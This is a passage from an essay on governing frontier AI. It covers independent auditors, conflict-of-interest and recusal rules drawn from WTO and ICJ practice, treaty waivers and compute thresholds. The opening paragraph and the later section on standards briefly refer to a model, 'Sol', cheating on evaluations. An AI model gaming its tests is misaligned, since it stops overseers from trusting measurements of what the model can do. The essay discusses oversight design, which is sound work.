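*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking much of this control away from developers. Auditors would choose the measurements and decide what counted as success, instead of checking the company's own choices. Ideally, they would register their methods before seeing any results, which would have settled how to count Sol's cheating. The company could correct factual mistakes in a draft and put its objections on record, but not dictate the conclusions. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an adverse inference.

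The proposed financial rules for auditors are stricter than those for most officials who write rules. Lead auditors could not hold shares directly in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Nobody's pay could depend on the result. The paper admits this is not enough, because auditors who hope for more work have a reason to please whoever hires them. It calls for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

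An auditor should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other industries typically limit a single client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but AI auditors might need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. People moving between developers and auditors would normally have to wait before working on an audit. Because experts are scarce, however, a recent employee of a developer might still handle a narrow technical question under a lead auditor without such ties, and the auditors would have to disclose this. This is a milder version of the rule of necessity, since it admits people with a conflict of interest only for the part of the work that needs them.

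Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. Several co-authors work for METR and other organisations that test AI models, so their employers could gain from a larger market for audits. This conflict of interest is a good reason to oversee the auditors, but not to leave the testing to developers.

The authors say auditors should be free from political influence, but their detailed rules are about shares, fees and jobs. A government institute could satisfy all those rules while testing a model from its own country's most valuable company. An international regime would also need a rule about nationality.

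### Whether a state is a party to its company's case

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has such a rule for the panels that hear disputes between its members. Its Dispute Settlement Understanding bars citizens of a country that is a party to the dispute, or has joined it as a third party, from sitting on the panel unless the parties agree otherwise. The rule applies without proof that a particular citizen is biased.

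The WTO also treats a company's dispute as its government's. In the aircraft subsidy cases, Boeing and Airbus had the most at stake, but the parties were the United States and the European side. Unless the parties agreed, no American or EU citizen could sit on the panels that first heard the cases.

Both AI proposals make it fairly easy to treat the state as a party. The IAIO would rule on how well a country regulated its companies. Under the draft treaty, each state promises not to permit a forbidden training run in its territory, so a finding that a company had carried one out would normally also be a finding against the state.

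The question is harder if a treaty imposes duties directly on companies. International law does not usually hold a government responsible for a private company's conduct, but the government may still want its company to win. In a 1924 case about a Greek businessman's contracts in Palestine, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state taking up its citizen's claim asserts a right of its own. On that reasoning, a government that sent lawyers to defend Heron would make itself a party. A government that stayed silent would not, although it might still expect tax revenue, jobs and military advantages from the model.

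A rule based on nationality means the tribunal does not have to decide whether Heron's home state has a stronger motive to protect the company or to guard against the model's risks, which it cannot easily tell. Governments do not always side with their companies. They investigate and fine them, sometimes heavily. Heron's home state might be the first to suffer if the model helped someone make a weapon, so it could even judge the company more harshly than a foreigner would. The state loses little under the rule, because it can still submit evidence and argue its case.

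Excluding only the home state would leave its competitors on the panel. The WTO also excludes complainants and third parties, but a country that stays out of the dispute can still supply a panellist even if its own industry would benefit. An AI treaty would do better to exclude the citizens of any state with a directly competing model. In the hypothetical Osprey dispute, that would exclude the citizens of all three states with large models.

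The International Court of Justice, by contrast, lets judges hear cases involving their own countries, and a party without a judge of its nationality may appoint one for that case. This meets Hobbes's fairness argument, because neither side has a judge the other lacks. The court normally has fifteen judges, so two probable partisans can cancel each other out and leave the decision to the others, whereas on a panel of three they would leave it to one person.

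Waivers need similar rules, because they can favour one company while looking like policy. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could allow activities that seem safe, such as medical applications, even above the 10²⁴ limit, unless the United States or China objected. The veto would stop either power from arranging an exception for itself alone, but each could accept the other's exception in return for its own, and everyone else would bear the extra risk. It would be safer to let all members vote on the general grounds for a waiver and have a panel without either power decide whether a particular model qualified.

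### If both leading powers abstain

Suppose the United States accuses a Chinese developer of exceeding the limit. If both countries withdraw from the case, the Executive Council has no members left to decide it. The draft treaty avoids this by letting both stay, but then China has to agree before the Council can find against it.

A larger council could decide without the two powers, though it might not know enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and report a common belief that just a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The rule of necessity would then bring both powers back, on the ground that nobody else was competent to decide.

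That should be a last resort, because experts can inform a tribunal without having a vote. American and Chinese specialists could explain the evidence and criticise each other's tests, and people from other countries could then decide. The WTO has a sensible rule for the expert groups that advise its panels. Citizens of the parties to a dispute may serve only if the parties jointly agree or, in exceptional circumstances, if the panel cannot find the scientific expertise elsewhere. Government officials of the parties may not serve.

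Judging a model also takes less knowledge than building one. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators could estimate how efficient a developer's methods were from the computation a model used and its benchmark scores, without learning the methods. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models, so a third country can acquire much of the skill. But a Chinese developer might not regard a close American ally as neutral, which was Munir Bey's complaint about the League Council. The regime would therefore have to train evaluators from many more countries before its first case.

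It is harder to see why a leading power would obey. A panel from smaller countries could rule against an American developer, and the American government could ignore it. The IAIO's import restrictions would give the ruling some force if enough large markets took part, since the developer would lose sales abroad even with its government's support. To strengthen this, Trager and colleagues would require members to write the restrictions into their own law as a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and politicians would have to act to prevent it. Trager and colleagues admit that the system could collapse if a few key markets left.

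A country that cannot judge its own cases may still be able to disable the tribunal that does. The United States had long-standing complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body and used its veto over appointments to block new members. By December 2019 too few members remained to hear new appeals. A country that lost before a panel could then stop the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that could not sit. An AI treaty with strict recusal rules would also need a way to appoint panellists when a leading power objected.

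### One standard or several

Someone arguing for the same strict standard at every stage could start with the figures for Sol. Excluding OpenAI and the American government from the ruling would achieve little if either had chosen how to count cheating, or if they could change the threshold during the case, as the NAFTA governments changed the meaning of Article 1105. States have the same interest at every stage, and it can distort their judgment at each one. If only the judges must be neutral, an interested state will influence the outcome at an earlier stage.

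The small number of developers supports this argument, since states voting on a threshold that covers only one model, or eight, know whose models they are. A single standard would also end the need to classify decisions, a step Security Council members have used for decades to avoid abstaining.

The case for varying the standard is strongest in the vote on Osprey, where a duty to abstain would leave either nobody or only the company's competitors to vote. Although a court can usually replace a judge who withdraws, a treaty body cannot replace a government that speaks for hundreds of millions of people about how much risk they should accept. That representation matters when states choose a threshold, but is irrelevant to whether Osprey used more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

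Delays and supermajorities can also protect people from a biased rule, but they do not help a developer when a competitor's government decides its case. An AI regime also needs countries to agree to join. The United States and China joined the WTO, where panels of other countries' citizens hear their disputes, but neither is likely to join an AI regime that gives it no vote on the limits. Vermeule would point out that a fully impartial body that the leading powers refuse to join may protect people less than a less impartial one that they accept.

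Both arguments support excluding the home state and its competitors from rulings on compliance. They differ on thresholds and test procedures, where a looser standard seems better justified as long as states make those choices early. States that fix the threshold and the method before developers train the models in question do so with some uncertainty about who will benefit. But if they reopen either one after seeing a model's score, they are deciding that model's case and should meet the same standard as a panel.

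AI changes fast enough to give states honest reasons to reopen both. The draft treaty's thirty-day emergency authority is a useful start, because an official with no company to protect would make the urgent change. But either of the two rival states on the Council could then let the change lapse, even if a model from its own country had prompted it. If that state had to abstain, its rival would decide alone, so the vote on whether to keep the change would need a larger council than the draft provides.
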